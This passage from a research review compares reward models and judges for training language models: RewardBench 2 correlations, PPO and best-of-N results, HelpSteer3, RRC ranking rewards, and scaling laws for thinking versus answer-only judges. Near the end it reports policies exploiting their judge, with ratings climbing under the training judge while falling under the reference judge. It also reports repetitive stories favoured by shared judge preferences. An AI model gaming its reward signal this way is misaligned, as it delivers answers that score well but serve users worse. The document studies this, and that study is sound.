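A judge's extra cost is justified only if its accuracy leads to better answers. Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict results in use. For best-of-N sampling, Tulu 3 SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. A model's RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers it selected.

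The Factuality category predicted the results best, while Focus and Ties predicted them less well. The figure may not hold for stronger language models. Malik and colleagues tried several as generators but excluded them because so many of the models' 16 answers were correct that choosing among them made little difference.

They also used 17 reward models, all scalar, to train Tulu 3 SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Tulu 3 SFT averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. The table gives the range of scores for each group of reward models.

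| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on Tulu data or a mix | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but poor (flipped labels) | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

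Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but above a score of about 50, higher accuracy made no visible difference. The nine models in the first row span 19 points on RewardBench 2, but their policies differ by only 1.2 points, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6.

The models built on Llama Instruct were the most accurate of the 17 and the best at picking among 16 answers, but they were among the worst for PPO. The model with the highest benchmark score raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. Without the three poor models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO results, calculated from the published scores, is −0.72. The correlation is negative because of which models the researchers chose to test, so it isn't evidence that accuracy itself does harm.

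Malik and colleagues attribute the penalty to a mismatch between reward model and policy. Both starting models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B that differ only in their later training, and it is unclear why this difference should matter so much. In best-of-N, the reward model only has to rank existing answers, whereas in PPO the policy keeps moving towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including kinds of answer that the reward model's training data never covered. They recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model instead of downloading the finished model.

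In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 experiments, accuracy also did not predict training results. Wang and colleagues used three scalar models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested the resulting policies on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. Llama scored 62.4 before this training.

| Scalar model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy's Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual data | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
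| HelpSteer3, English data | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 |

The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the weakest policy. This may be partly because each policy was trained on the same prompts as its reward model, so this one was trained on multilingual requests. Arena Hard also uses a language model as judge, and such judges often favour long answers. The multilingual reward model was relatively insensitive to length, which helped it on RM-Bench but may have lowered its policy's score on Arena Hard.

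### The same data, used for ranking and for rewards

Unlike these experiments, *RRC*, published in August 2026, compares the two designs. The researchers trained a scalar model and a reasoning judge from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama on HelpSteer3's preference labels. The judge also learned from the annotators' written comments, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the judge ranked answers much better than the scalar model.

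Each reward model was then used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the policy's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's. The policy trained with the judge won 31.4 per cent of the comparisons and the one trained with the scalar model won 30.5 per cent, a difference well within sampling error. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained with the judge led by 2.6 points.

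The researchers blame the way a judge's verdict is turned into a reward. The usual method shows the judge a new answer beside a reference answer and uses the probability of the verdict token as the score. But once a judge has written out an argument for one answer, it is nearly certain to choose that answer, so the score shows which answer the judge prefers but very little about how strongly. In a related test with a pointwise judge, 88 per cent of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

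Suppose a policy writes four answers, of which three beat the reference by different amounts and one loses to it. Their probabilities of beating the reference are close to 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO, the algorithm that also trained RM-R1, turns these into advantages of 0.58 for each of the first three answers and −1.73 for the last. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer but not to prefer the best of the other three.

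The remedy is to use the judge only for comparisons. In self-competitive ranking, the judge compares the policy's answers with one another, and each answer's reward is proportional to the number of others it beats. The four answers now get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the verdicts are circular, a program keeps the ones with the most votes and drops those that conflict with them. In anchor-guided ranking, the judge compares each answer with a fixed set of answers written beforehand by another model, and the answer's reward is the number of those it beats.

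The table gives the AlpacaEval 2 results for policies that reason before answering.

| Source of the reward | 3B reward model | 8B reward model | Training time (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 27.4 | – |
| Scalar model | 30.5 | 33.2 | 8.2 hours |
| Judge, verdict probability | 31.4 | 35.8 | 10.5 hours |
| Judge, ranking among answers | 36.4 | 38.7 | 13.2 hours |
| The same, 8 votes | 37.8 | 40.0 | 15.2 hours |
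| Judge, ranking against anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 | 10.6 hours |
| The same, 8 votes | 37.5 | 41.3 | 11.8 hours |

Ranking added five points for the smaller judge. More computation doesn't explain the gain. With as many judgments as ranking uses, the probability method reached 32.8 with majority voting and 30.1 with averaged probabilities. A policy built on Qwen2.5-7B also did better with ranking, and results on the other benchmarks mostly show the same pattern.

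Some of the paper's explanation is less convincing than its results. It argues that ranking rewards reflect how much better one answer is than another. This is true of ranking against anchors, since two answers of similar quality will beat a similar number of anchors. But a complete ranking of eight answers against each other always gives the same eight evenly spaced rewards, however far ahead the winner is. The training times are also puzzling, because the anchor method was faster even though comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 judgments, while eight answers make only 28 pairs.

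A useful control would rank the answers by the scalar model's scores and reward them by rank in the same way. If that helped the scalar model too, some of the gain would come from the even spacing of the rewards rather than from the judge.

NVIDIA's RLBFF judge keeps rewards from bunching together in another way. Its reward is log P(Yes) − log P(No), which spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but their rewards are 4.6 and 6.9. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with this judge, its score on a newer version of Arena Hard rose from 44.0 to 55.6. Training it with their Bradley-Terry model instead raised the score to only 47.5.

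The judge led by 8.1 points, but the comparison favours it in several ways. The judge learned from principles and received a suitable one for each prompt. It also started from Qwen3-32B, the same model as the policy, while the Bradley-Terry model started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Malik and colleagues found a penalty for a mismatch even between two closely related models, so the mismatch between Llama and Qwen could account for some of the gap.

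### Thinking and answer-only judges in training

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, from October 2026, compares generative judges that reason with generative judges that give only a verdict. It includes no scalar model, but it bears on the choice between generative and scalar models because an answer-only judge, like a scalar model, writes no reasoning and costs little more to run.

The task was creative writing. The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, called Gold, on pairs of Reddit stories labelled by readers' votes. Gold's verdicts matched the readers' votes on 79 per cent of new pairs. The researchers then trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce Gold's verdicts. At every size, the thinking judges matched those verdicts more often than the answer-only judges did.

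Next, the researchers used the judges to train policies by online direct preference optimization (DPO). The policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge compares them in both orders and picks one each time, and training makes the preferred story more likely relative to the other. The researchers then used Gold to compare stories from different stages of training and converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on the scale used in chess.

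In seven of the eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating than the one trained with the thinking judge. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters. The lead averaged 126 points across all eight settings, equivalent to winning about 67 per cent of comparisons, and was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings in five of them. Policies trained with thinking judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

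In one run, for example, a policy was trained with a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge that had learned to imitate Gold. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 under that judge but fell from 803 to 502 under Gold. More training of the judge could also lead to a worse policy. A thinking judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 per cent.

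The explanation in *RRC* doesn't fit this case, because online DPO uses only the verdict, not its probability. The researchers hypothesize instead that a thinking judge may learn arguments that work for human stories but become unreliable as the policy's stories change.

They also give several reasons for caution. The answer-only judges were trained to imitate verdicts, while the thinking judges were trained by reinforcement learning, so the experiment compares two training methods as well as two formats. The experiment covers only one kind of writing and one family of models. Most importantly, Gold is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model and may share preferences with the answer-only judges that have nothing to do with good writing. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line.

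To check Gold's verdicts, the researchers had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compare the policies' best stories in two settings. It picked the answer-only story in 42 of 80 comparisons, which they call inconclusive. But the result counts against Gold's ratings, which imply that the answer-only policies should have won about 27 of 40 comparisons in one setting and 33 of 40 in the other. They won 17 and 25. The Qwen3 model used different criteria and saw each pair in only one order, so the error may lie in its verdicts rather than Gold's. Still, the size of the answer-only lead, and perhaps its existence, depends on which model is the judge.
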